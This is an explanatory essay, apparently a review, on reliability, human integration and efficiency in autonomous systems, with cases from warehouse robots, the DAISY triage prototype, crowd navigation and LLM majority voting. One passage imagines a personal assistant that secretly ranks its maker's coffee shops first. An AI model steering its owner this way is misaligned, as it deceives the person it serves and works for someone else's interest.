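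How much people check in practice is an empirical question. They may check too little, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did, or keep checking after it has stopped being worthwhile. The burden of checking does seem to bother people. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying answers.

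An agent could reduce the burden by marking doubtful results, but only if its confidence scores are informative. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that looks for bugs and gives almost every warning a confidence of about 70%. Those scores could be accurate on average without helping programmers decide which warnings to check. In another scenario, a team automatically blocks any code change that the agent flags with more than 85% confidence. The team later finds that warnings given at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, and that it has blocked dozens of good changes.

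Predictability matters for physical robots too, because a worker who can't guess where a robot is going has to watch it. Ma and colleagues describe a method that encourages warehouse robots to keep to set lanes, or "highways", between the shelves, which makes their movements more consistent and avoids head-on collisions. Highways sacrificed very little efficiency in a simulated warehouse, where route planning became much faster and the routes as a whole stayed within a chosen margin of the optimum.

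### The need for reliability grows with autonomy

If an agent gets 10% of payments wrong, and a clerk who approves each payment before it goes out catches nine in ten of those errors, only 1% of payments go out wrong. Without the clerk, the agent's error rate would have to fall to 1% to achieve the same result.

The clerk's catch rate has to be measured, because someone who has just approved 300 correct invoices may not check the next one carefully. If the clerk catches only half of the mistakes, 5% of payments go out wrong, and the department has less protection than it thinks.

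Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be tolerable as an assistant but cannot be left to work alone. They point out that AI coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the suggestions before using them. Often nobody checks a customer service chatbot's replies before the customer sees them, so its mistakes take effect immediately. In a companion essay, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks observes that most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges".

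A programmer who can reject a bad suggestion in two seconds may reasonably prefer a fast assistant to a careful one, because each failure wastes so little time. The case for reliability is much stronger for work that nobody reviews, or that people can't review quickly.

Brooks thinks laboratory demonstrations hide the size of the gap between attended and unattended work. In the lab, graduate students help a robot through its task, but a customer has to manage without the people who built it. Brooks wants a robot in everyday use to succeed 99.9% of the time. He expects reaching that level to take at least ten years of steady improvement after the first demonstration, and each further nine (99.99%, for example) to take another ten.

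Even a 99.9% success rate may not feel like "every time", because a robot that attempts 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day, and a fleet of thirty would fail about thirty times. Brooks's timetable is a rule of thumb from almost five decades of working with physical robots. It may not apply to software agents, since their makers can update every copy overnight.

### Deployments break the assumptions behind optimal plans

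An optimal plan is optimal only for the problem as specified, and the real problem may be different. Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-Agent Systems for the Real World*, list some of the ways this happens. Networks drop out or slow down, tasks and goals change partway through, software gives bad advice, and users make mistakes or do things nobody planned for. *Multi-Agent System for Orchestrating Retrieval and Multimodal Reasoning in Cloud Environments* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most multiagent systems built on language models, which implicitly assume reliable execution. In real cloud services, agents fail or time out, and one failure can set off others.

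It is an empirical claim that these disturbances are common enough to make a robust system better than an optimised one. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from warehouses.

Kiva Systems made robots that carry shelves of products to workers, who pick out the items for each order. Wurman, D’Andrea and Mountz (2008) explain in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* why Kiva didn't try to calculate the best overall plan for a warehouse. Orders arrived all day, there could be hundreds of thousands of storage bins to choose from, and nobody could predict how quickly a worker would respond. They conclude that "any optimized solution is likely to be fragile".

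Kiva's software instead made each decision as it came up, using rules of thumb. To choose a shelf for an order, for example, it weighed the shelf's distance against how many of the needed products it held. At one site an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto the warehouse floor. Staff blocked off the area in the software, the robots went around it, and the workers kept filling orders.

Kiva's early systems seem to have used more robots than they needed. In *Kiva Systems Founders Share Company’s Story at Robotics Invest Event in Boston*, Contreras (2023) reports Wurman's account of an analysis done five years after the first installations at the office supplier Staples. According to the analysis, the algorithms could have run the whole building with two-thirds of the robots. Some of the extra robots may still have been useful as spares.

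Kiva didn't put reliability ahead of productivity either. Wurman and colleagues write that Staples cared most about workers filling orders at more than twice the old rate. Robustness helped Kiva achieve this, because a broken robot didn't stop the whole floor as a broken conveyor would.

Ma and colleagues explain why optimal routes in particular can be fragile. An efficient plan might have one robot leave a crossing just as the next arrives. Real robots can't time their movements perfectly, so small delays can force repeated replanning, which takes time. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues turn the plan into a schedule with slack, the gap between the earliest and latest times a robot may enter a place. A robot that can enter a crossing between second 11 and second 16 has five seconds of slack, so arriving two seconds late doesn't require a new plan. They report testing this approach in simulation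 and on real robots.

Human behaviour is hard to predict. In *Lessons Learned from Large-Scale Mobile Robot Deployments in Warehouse Environments*, Elliott, Raimbert and colleagues describe a fleet of more than 30 robots that worked alongside human pickers and helped fill 3,000 to 7,000 orders a day. Their simulation assumed that a picker would walk to the nearest visible robot. Real pickers walked past single robots to reach clusters, where they could pick several items at once. Small differences like this greatly affected how well the algorithms performed. In later deployments, the company could give pickers displays telling them where to go, which made the pickers more predictable but added the cost of the devices.

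The order data was messy too. The same shelf location might arrive as 100-2-3-6, 100236 or 100020306. Elliott and colleagues wrote software to interpret these variations, because the problem was common and the warehouse had a limited number of locations. Other problems, such as a missing product code, were rarer and harder to resolve, so the system passed those orders to people with carts.

A short trial can miss problems like these. In an interview with Robotics & Automation News (2026), a robotics supplier compares a pilot project to a Formula 1 car, which a good team with a large budget can build to excel on one measure. For a warehouse robot, that measure is usually throughput, and the supplier says maintainability and reliability are difficult to add to the design later.

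All of these accounts come from people describing their own systems, and none directly compares a robust design with an optimised one in the same warehouse. They show that optimal plans can fail in practice, but not how often the extra robots, slack or devices are worthwhile. The answer may also differ for AI agents. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled simulated tool failures and changes in data format well, but many had trouble when a user phrased the same request differently.

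## The case for fitting machines into human work

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. It never brings the wrong drugs and never breaks down. But it reaches one ward at seven in the morning, when the night nurses are briefing the day nurses and nobody is free to sign for a delivery. The robot waits with its drawers locked, so the ward works worse than before and patients get their tablets late, even though the robot meets its specification.

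An engineer could fairly reply that the specification was wrong and add a delivery window, but somebody first has to find out when the nurses are busy, who may sign, and what the ward does when a delivery is late. Nobody can learn this from the robot's failure rate. People who put human integration first think such details largely decide whether anyone can depend on a machine. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of US workshops, warn that coordination between a system and its operator can itself introduce failures. They want engineers to account for integration throughout a system's design and working life.

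### What makes a machine a team player

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They started from joint activity, in which people coordinate an extended set of actions, as a relay team does. This requires people to agree to work together, to be able to predict and direct one another's actions, and to have common ground.

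Klein and colleagues call this often unspoken agreement the Basic Compact. Each party accepts some shared goals, gives up some short-term advantage for them and helps to repair misunderstandings. Drivers on a motorway keep to a similar compact even though their destinations differ. Anyone who drops out of the compact has to signal it. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. The medicine robot would give such a signal if it responded to a low battery by alerting the ward that it couldn't finish the round and listing the drugs still on board. If it stopped in a corridor without alerting anyone, it would break the compact, even if it stopped safely.

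Mutual predictability matters because people can plan their work only if they know roughly what their teammates, human or machine, will do. Suppose one delivery robot arrives at a random time between 8:30 and 9:30, and another always arrives at 9:10. The first arrives ten minutes earlier on average, but a nurse who has to meet it must be free from 8:30 and will wait an average of half an hour. She doesn't have to wait for the second. Klein and colleagues point out that making machines more adaptable can make them less predictable. A robot that keeps finding quicker routes would therefore have to announce its new delivery times before switching to them.

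People can direct a machine if they can change what it does as conditions and priorities change. Klein and colleagues recommend explicit policies, which are limits on a machine's behaviour that people can alter without rewriting its code. A head nurse might bar the robot from a bay with an infectious patient, and the robot would have to stay out from that moment. Kiva's warehouse staff had this kind of control when they blocked off the floor around the electrician.

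Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check. The display gave everyone the same information but didn't show who had taken it in. The robot could help maintain common ground by repeating a nurse's changes to the delivery list, so she knows it has received them.

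Three of the ten challenges apply the Basic Compact, predictability and directability to machines. The other seven are mostly about maintaining common ground and adjusting plans without too much effort.

| Challenge | What the medicine robot might do |
|---|---|
| Adequate models of the others | Treat three unanswered alerts as a sign that the ward is in difficulty |
| Revealing status and intentions | Display its next stop and the reason for any delay |
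| Interpreting signals | Wait when a nurse holds up a hand |
| Goal negotiation | Offer to bring an urgent drug first, and list the deliveries that would then be late |
| Collaborative planning | Propose a round that staff can revise while it is under way |
| Attention management | Warn of a delay early, and alert only the people it affects |
| Cost control | Combine minor notices into one message |

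Managing attention is especially difficult. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on the wings without showing the pilots that anything is wrong. When the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may take over too late or unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late. Alarms also take up attention. If a nurse needs half a minute to read a notice and a useful one saves her 20 minutes, notices are worth sending only if more than one in 40 is useful.

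The ten challenges draw on research into human teamwork and on cases from aviation and the military. Klein and colleagues reported no experiment showing that machines that met these challenges performed better. They wrote that no machine then existing or on the horizon could fully take part in the Basic Compact. Language models have since made some of the challenges easier, such as interpreting a hurried message, but they haven't removed the conflict between adaptability and predictability. That conflict may be worse for a model whose behaviour can change overnight with an update.

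### High automation with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) asks for many of the same behaviours, including visible status and predictable responses, but rejects the idea that computers are teammates. He sees them as devices that people operate, and holds that good design keeps human responsibility clear.

Shneiderman mainly criticizes a scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Designers who use this scale will assume that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman puts automation and control on separate axes, so a system can have a lot of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, while the user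 frames the picture and can tap the screen to focus somewhere else.

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine chooses a safe dose for that patient and explains the limits |
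| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels |

The design with high levels of both human control and automation also includes a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of pain-relief pumps. It achieves both by letting the patient decide when to ask for relief while the machine limits the dose to a safe amount. For any single decision, though, more automation still means less human control. If a patient in agony squeezes the trigger after reaching the limit, either the patient's request or the machine's limit has to prevail.

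Shneiderman considers both excessive human control and excessive automation dangerous. An airbag has to deploy before anyone could approve it, and interlocks on jet engines rightly stop pilots from reversing thrust until a sensor indicates that the plane is on the ground. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of excessive automation. Its designers believed that the automatic flight-control system couldn't fail, although it relied on a single sensor. They left the system out of the manual, and pilots received no training in how to override it.

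Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until those measures exist, the framework is more useful for thinking up designs than for showing that a design has achieved high levels of both.

### Research on partnerships and citizens

After more than 25 years of work on software agents, Virginia and Frank Dignum wrote in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* (2020) that agents had not delivered on their promise in e-commerce, web services, serious games or social simulation. They blamed the lack of an agent platform that outsiders could readily use, and agent designs that left out essential features of the problems they were supposed to solve.

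Many of these designs followed the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program stores beliefs, goals and commitments and uses them to choose its actions. The model could give a video game character consistent goals, but it didn't explain how to connect this planning with moving a body around a room. It also describes people poorly, because they often act on habit, social convention or a split-second decision. The warehouse simulation in which every picker walked to the nearest robot had a similar flaw.

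Dignum and Dignum propose agents that first identify the social situation and then do what is normal in it. The agents deliberate about goals and values only when the situation is unfamiliar or uncertain. Dignum and Dignum present this as a sketch that still needs testing. Their complaint about platforms is outdated, since language models now make it easy for outsiders to build agents. But an agent that processes invoices perfectly and ignores who is allowed to approve them is still open to their complaint about missing features.

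Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, in *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, also criticise AI research, for concentrating on efficiency at the expense of resilience and acceptance. The resulting systems suit the laboratory but may never reach real use. They call a partnership trustworthy by design if its people and machines can rely on each other, organise themselves to use each other's strengths and make up for each other's weaknesses, and be held accountable. This definition covers more than the machine's reliability, because the machine also depends on people, as the medicine robot depends on a nurse to sign.

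In one of their imagined cases, two relief workers, David and Tom, use 1,000 small drones to survey a city after an earthquake. A fire alert appears for an industrial area, and a third of the drones there are lost. David assumes that the fire destroyed them, but Tom reports from the site that all is clear. It then emerges that Tom had asked the swarm to scout for him, though he denies that the losses are his fault. The drones may have done just what he asked. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that the swarm should have predicted the risks and let Tom decide whether to accept them. Investigators would need a record that traced the crashes to particular decisions in order to settle who was responsible.

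David and Tom at least chose to use the drones. The runner in Chicago had no say in how the delivery robots behaved. Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, want to design for such people too, and use "citizen" for anyone who uses an AI system or whom it directly affects. They propose giving each citizen a personal agent that learns the person's preferences, keeps private data on a local device or with a trusted third party, and deals with companies' systems on the person's behalf. It might, for example, charge an electric car when renewable power is cheap. They set four requirements, which could apply to the car like this:

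- **Citizen-aware:** the agent learns that the car must be ready by seven, without telling the power company why.
- **Citizen-beneficial:** the system offers a discount that makes it worth charging later, when demand is low.
- **Citizen-sensitive:** people who work nights and can't charge then don't always end up paying the most.
- **Citizen-auditable:** the owner can find out why the car didn't charge, in terms a non-expert understands, and correct the agent.

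The plan works only if the personal agent acts in its owner's interest. Ramchurn and colleagues imagine an assistant that suggests coffee shops for a meeting and puts its maker's own shops at the top of the list. The owner may not realise this.

Researchers have held workshops on this programme every year since 2023. Du, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025*, include a study by Park and Singh of how food banks could share out food. Their program recommends items to households so as to maximise

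ω × H + (1 − ω) × C

where H is the households' satisfaction, C is the benefit to the food bank (such as using up food before it expires) and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. In simulations, a weight of 0.2 led to less waste than considering only the households' preferences. Surprisingly, it also led to greater satisfaction, perhaps because the food went further.

Park and Singh also tested whether a persuasive message would make real people more willing to accept a substitute for the food they wanted. People accepted 62.5% of substitutes without a message and 63.7% with one. Neither this difference nor the difference in their satisfaction was significant. The message was the only part of the design tested on people, so the gains come from simulated households.

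In *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026*, Yazdanpanah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2026) highlight a keynote by Roxana Rădulescu on problems with several stakeholders and conflicting objectives. They argue that a single reward signal can't capture the trade-offs between these objectives. A food bank could achieve a high combined score while repeatedly offering bread to a household that can't eat wheat.

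### DAISY in the emergency department

DAISY is a real prototype of a hospital triage assistant, unlike the imaginary one discussed earlier. Researchers at the University of York developed it with a local hospital trust. In *Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System*, Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues (2023) began by mapping how an emergency department works. A receptionist takes a first look at the patient. A triage clinician asks about symptoms, measures vital signs and judges the urgency. A treating clinician then examines the patient and decides on a plan. DAISY gathers much of the information that the triage clinician would otherwise collect.

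A patient who agrees to use DAISY goes to a bay with a touchscreen and medical devices. DAISY collects demographic data (such as age and sex), anatomical data (where the problem is), subjective data (the symptoms the patient reports) and objective data (temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen).

An emergency doctor devised the rules that turn these data into suggestions. DAISY lists condition a as a possibility if

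dem(a, D) ∧ anat(a, A) ∧ subj(a, S) ∧ obj(a, O)

where D, A, S and O are the demographic, anatomical, subjective and objective data, each function is the test that the rule for condition a applies to those data, and ∧ means "and". The rule for meningitis works like this:

- The patient can have any demographic characteristics.
- The problem is in the head or neck.
- The patient has a rash, or finds light painful, or has both a headache and vomiting.
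- At least two vital signs are abnormal: a temperature below 36°C or above 37.9°C, a pulse above 90, or more than 20 breaths a minute.

A patient with a headache and vomiting, a temperature of 38.4°C, a pulse of 96 and 16 breaths a minute passes all four tests, so meningitis appears in the report. With a pulse of 90, only the temperature would count as abnormal and meningitis would not appear. This sharp cut-off is crude, but a clinician can see exactly where it lies, and medical experts can edit the rules. The University of York's *DAISY* page explains that the team chose rules to make the system's decisions transparent and keep them in line with a human clinician's.

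*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) uses DAISY, a robot-assisted triage system, as a case study in which fitting into established professional workflows is essential. DAISY gives the clinician a report with the patient's data, possible conditions, and suggested tests, referrals and simple treatments such as painkillers. The clinician can confirm, add or remove suggestions, and decides on the diagnosis and treatment. York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals announced the robot's arrival in Scarborough as that of "a new colleague" (*Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system*, 2025), the kind of language Shneiderman objects to.

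Clinicians the team interviewed liked the idea but had reservations. According to the University of York, all of them stressed intuition and non-verbal cues. A nurse may notice that a patient is grey and sweating before asking any questions, but the patient may not mention it on a form. One participant wanted proof that DAISY "does not miss anything".

The published tests fall well short of that. Ashaolu and colleagues ran DAISY on 6,237 synthetic patients, and their medical expert judged about 82% of its output correct (16,995 of 20,790 items, presumably individual suggestions). A clinician on the team had made up the patients, so the test wasn't independent. All the patients also had normal blood oxygen, so the test couldn't show how DAISY handles people whose oxygen is dangerously low. Twelve people with a computer science background tried the prototype, and their average agreement with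 the statement that it is reliable was 3 out of 5, or neutral. Real records were of limited help because the University of York found that they lacked the triage assessments needed to check DAISY's answers.

A study with real patients has since finished. ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), a clinical trials registry entry, records that 156 patients at Scarborough Hospital had enrolled by 31 March 2026. It listed no results as of 8 April. Each patient used DAISY for up to half an hour, with a researcher in the cubicle, and then returned to the same place in the queue. The study examines whether patients find DAISY acceptable and how well its reports agree with clinicians' opinions. It can't show whether clinicians make better decisions with the reports or whether patients wait less. It also excluded patients who needed urgent transfer to the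 resuscitation area, so it provides little evidence about how DAISY would handle the most obvious emergencies.

Other triage software has done better in practice. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses using an AI tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. This supports the general idea of helping nurses with triage, but it isn't evidence that DAISY's rules or its half-hour session would have the same effect.

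### Whether fitting in preserves bad procedures

The main objection to designing machines around existing work is that the work may be bad. DAISY's rules come from National Health Service guidelines and practices and from one consultant's experience. If doctors tend to miss heart attacks in women, rules based on their judgement will miss them too. Kiva's robots raised productivity by changing the job so that workers no longer had to walk to the shelves, whereas a design that kept the old procedure might have given each worker a better map.

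Ramchurn and colleagues share much of this worry. They note that designers often start from a human-only arrangement and put a machine into one of the roles, which can increase people's workload and miss more efficient ways of working. This approach can also reinforce prejudice. Suppose a security guard who is suspicious of people in certain clothes corrects a program that picks out possible intruders on camera. The program learns to flag those people, and its flags then strengthen the guard's suspicion, so each one's choices become easier to predict from the other's.

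Their reply is to design the partnership as a whole, trying different divisions of work between people and machines and improving both over several rounds. They cite two studies of disaster response teams. In one, a scheduling program replaced the team leader and gave members some choice over their tasks. This could lead to poor choices for the team as a whole, because the program didn't account for people's constraints and often couldn't warn them of the consequences. In the other, a person mediated between the program and the team, a job that existed only because of the program. This arrangement performed best, and it also beat a team made up only of people.

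Ramchurn and colleagues also accept that people may sometimes need to take roles subordinate to machines, which staff might not welcome. Trials cost money, and more complex partnerships are harder to verify. Explicit rules help with part of the problem, since a doctor who discovers that DAISY's rules miss heart attacks in women can find the rule responsible and change it. But somebody still has to look for the mistake, and comparing DAISY's reports with clinicians' opinions won't reveal it if the clinicians make the same mistake.

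A hospital that took the reply seriously would test several arrangements, including those that fit least comfortably into its current routine. DAISY might collect information before the nurse sees the patient, or it might send patients with certain symptoms straight for a blood test. The hospital might also try spending the same money on another nurse. It would then compare how many emergencies each arrangement missed and how long patients waited.

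## The case for putting efficiency and capability first

Companies mostly buy autonomous systems to do work faster or for less money. Staples, for example, wanted Kiva's warehouse robots mainly to fill orders faster. Several of the best arguments for putting efficiency first are about how speed and low cost make a machine more dependable, so supporters of this view don't have to defend unreliable machines.

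### Systems have to pay for themselves

A clerk who earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each invoice costs the accounts department $5 per invoice. An agent that cost $6 per invoice would lose the department money even if it never made a mistake. An agent that costs 50 cents per invoice and gets 5% of them wrong could still be worth buying. If each mistake takes $30 of the clerk's time to fix, the average cost per invoice is $0.50 + 0.05 × $30 = $2.

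*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) estimates how much work machines could take over in different countries. It counts a task as exposed to automation only if current technology can take on a meaningful share of it at sufficient quality, reliability and effective cost. A task that machines can do reliably therefore doesn't count if using them is too expensive.

Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company that closed in 2020, shows how hard it can be to raise money for safety. It spent almost two years on safety engineering, but its co-founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that "all of that work is invisible", as SlashGear reported. Investors couldn't easily tell whether the company's driverless run had really carried only a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident. FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure* lists the emphasis on safety among the causes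 of the company's downfall, but *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) reports that Seltz-Axmacher blamed timing most. Trucking companies, the potential customers, might also have valued safety work that investors couldn't see.

The adoption argument counts against reliability only where extra reliability costs more than the failures it prevents. Up to that point, buyers want both reliability and efficiency. But buyers count only their own costs. A delivery company's accounts don't include the risk to the runner who had to step into the road in Chicago, so a fleet that pays for itself may still be less reliable than it should be.

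### When a late answer is a failure

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and an instruction to start a generator is little use after the lights have gone out. Engineers call this a hard deadline. With a hard deadline, reliability is

R = P(the answer is correct and T ≤ D)

where T is the time the system takes to answer and D is the deadline. A program that is always right but meets its deadline only 80% of the time is 80% reliable.

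Robots that move among people face such deadlines many times a second. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) simulates a robot crossing a 14-metre corridor. Every tenth of a second, the robot tries 512 random variations on its current plan, each covering the next four seconds. It scores them on their progress and on how close they come to people, then averages them, giving the best the most weight.

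*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a real robot with a limit of 0.1 seconds for planning its path, and uses specialised hardware to predict people's movements in less time than that. At the robot's top speed of 2 metres per second, it and a person walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second get 32 centimetres closer between plans. If planning took a second, they would get more than three metres closer while the robot relied on out-of-date information. Mundane's planner needs about 3 milliseconds.

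The second deadline for Mundane's robot is to reach the end of the corridor within 20 seconds, nearly three times as long as it would need in an empty corridor. Mundane compared a planner that treats people as standing still with one that predicts where they will walk, running each 100 times at three levels of crowding.

| Pedestrians | Treats people as still: arrives | Treats people as still: collides | Predicts movement: arrives | Predicts movement: runs out of time |
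|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% | 93% | 7% |
| 4 | 29% | 71% | 78% | 22% |
| 7 | 18% | 82% | 41% | 59% |

The predictive planner never hit anyone, and a hospital might accept its late arrivals if the robot were carrying clean towels and got there eventually. But a robot carrying a defibrillator would have failed 59 times in 100 in the densest crowd.

When a task has a deadline, being fast enough to meet it is part of being reliable, so speed and reliability don't conflict until the system is that fast. Finishing earlier adds nothing to reliability. If the deadline allows, a robot that could arrive in ten seconds might do better to take fifteen and keep further away from people. The two goals conflict when the more careful plan would miss the deadline.

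### How caution can stop a robot

The late arrivals in Mundane's simulation resemble what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains that in complex enough surroundings, a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists.

This result usually occurs when the robot predicts each person's movements separately. Because people can turn or speed up, the area where a person might be grows the further ahead the robot looks. In a crowd these areas soon merge and cover the floor, and a planner that has to avoid all of them can't find a path. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that planning for the worst case has the advantage of needing only correct limits on how people can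 move, not accurate predictions of their behaviour. But it can freeze the robot in dense crowds.

More accurate predictions help in sparse crowds, but Trautman argues that even perfect ones would not solve the problem. Suppose a robot can predict exactly where three friends walking side by side down a corridor would go if nothing got in their way. It will treat the corridor as blocked, although they would probably move apart to let it through. Mundane's pedestrians follow the straight lines and circles that the planner assumes, and nothing in the simulation makes them step aside. The robot's predictions are therefore close to perfect, but it still runs out of time.

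The remedy is to predict everyone's movements jointly, with the robot as a member of the crowd. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give a probability to each whole set of paths, one for the robot and one for each person nearby. They start from how likely each path is on its own and multiply the results together. Then, for every pair of travellers at every moment, they multiply by

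1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, α sets the strength of the effect (from 0 to 1) and h sets the safety margin. With α = 1 and 2h² = 0.5 metres, this factor is 0.98 for two people two metres apart, 0.39 at 25 centimetres and 0 if they collide. A set of paths in which the robot goes ahead and two people each shift slightly can then be more probable than one in which the robot stops. The robot takes the first step of the most probable set, looks again and repeats the calculation.

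Trautman and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot in a sun hat had to cross six metres of floor. An operator stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither of them was making progress towards avoiding a collision. These stops counted as unsafe runs:

- With separate predictions, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe.
- With joint prediction, 28% of 89 runs were unsafe.
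- With joint prediction that also estimated where people were heading, 19% of 108 runs were unsafe.

The robot that predicted people separately tended to creep along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. The best joint planner was safer and, at most crowd densities, nearly as fast as a person steering the robot by remote control. In that comparison, efficiency and safety improved together.

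Safety and efficiency conflicted when Trautman and colleagues tested a simpler planner, which headed straight for the goal and slowed down or stopped whenever a collision seemed too likely. It had no unsafe runs, but above about 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward. A designer who wants a robot that can cross a lunchtime crowd therefore has to accept that an operator will stop it in about one run in five.

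Like San Francisco's stalled taxis, a stopped robot can do harm, for example if a patient is waiting for what it is carrying. Trautman and colleagues add that people can't easily tell whether a stopped robot is waiting for them or switched off.

Joint prediction works only if people cooperate. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that steers robots away from places where they are likely to freeze, but the method can't prevent freezing altogether without people's help. For *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues asked 80 people, in pairs, to build block towers in a cramped workspace while a robot drove between the tables. They compared five approaches to predicting people's movements, including making no prediction. People often didn't make way for the robot when it made way for them, and the methods that assumed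 cooperation did no better than simpler ones. When the robot moved more efficiently, people were often less efficient and less comfortable. A hospital that timed only the robot could therefore record an improvement even though its nurses got less done.

Results have been better in more open spaces. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports that a robot made 20 trips across a busy science museum, often with about ten people nearby, without colliding or freezing. But a supervisor had to hold the robot's handle throughout, and visitors may have been making way for the supervisor.

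### How cheap computation buys reliability

An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time completes only 36% of its invoices correctly, if the steps are independent. Cheap computation offers a way out, because the agent can attempt each step several times and take a vote. One rule is to keep going until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the attempts are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

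pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where p is the success rate of a single attempt. With p = 0.95 and k = 3, each step succeeds about 99.985% of the time, and 99.7% of invoices come out right. This takes an average of about 3.3 attempts per step.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, an agent that got one move in a thousand wrong would have almost no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise its chance to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, used a small, cheap model and finished the puzzle without an error. They also discarded answers that were too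 long or badly formatted, since these tended to come with faulty reasoning. By their estimate, choosing the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with other commercial models.

An ordinary program can solve the puzzle too. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to know whether unreliable components could carry out a very long series of instructions, and they gave the model the strategy in advance. The method needs steps small enough that the model's most common answer is the right one, and resolving a disputed invoice is hard to divide into such steps.

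The cost of extra attempts is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, voting that multiplies an agent's running costs by 3.3 would cost no more in about six months than a single attempt does today.

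Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. They also find that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year when models first reach it to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Buyers also may not see these savings. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because larger models offset the falling prices. A department that moves to the newest model every year may have no money left for repeated attempts.

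A more basic limit is that attempts are rarely independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the formula

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts, ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors and N_eff is the number of independent votes they are worth. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes. Thirteen are worth 2.8, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

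Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

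For 98.4% of those questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting couldn't identify it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so even a perfect way of choosing among their answers would score at most 94.8%. In a set of graduate-level science questions, by contrast, there was no question that every model got wrong.

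These results are the best argument for putting capability first. When models share a blind spot, asking them again doesn't help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding, that is, tying answers to sources such as the text of the law. Whether more capable models have become more reliable is a separate, empirical question. Invoices are a relatively easy case because an agent can check a total against the purchase order, and that kind of check can identify a single right answer among fifteen.

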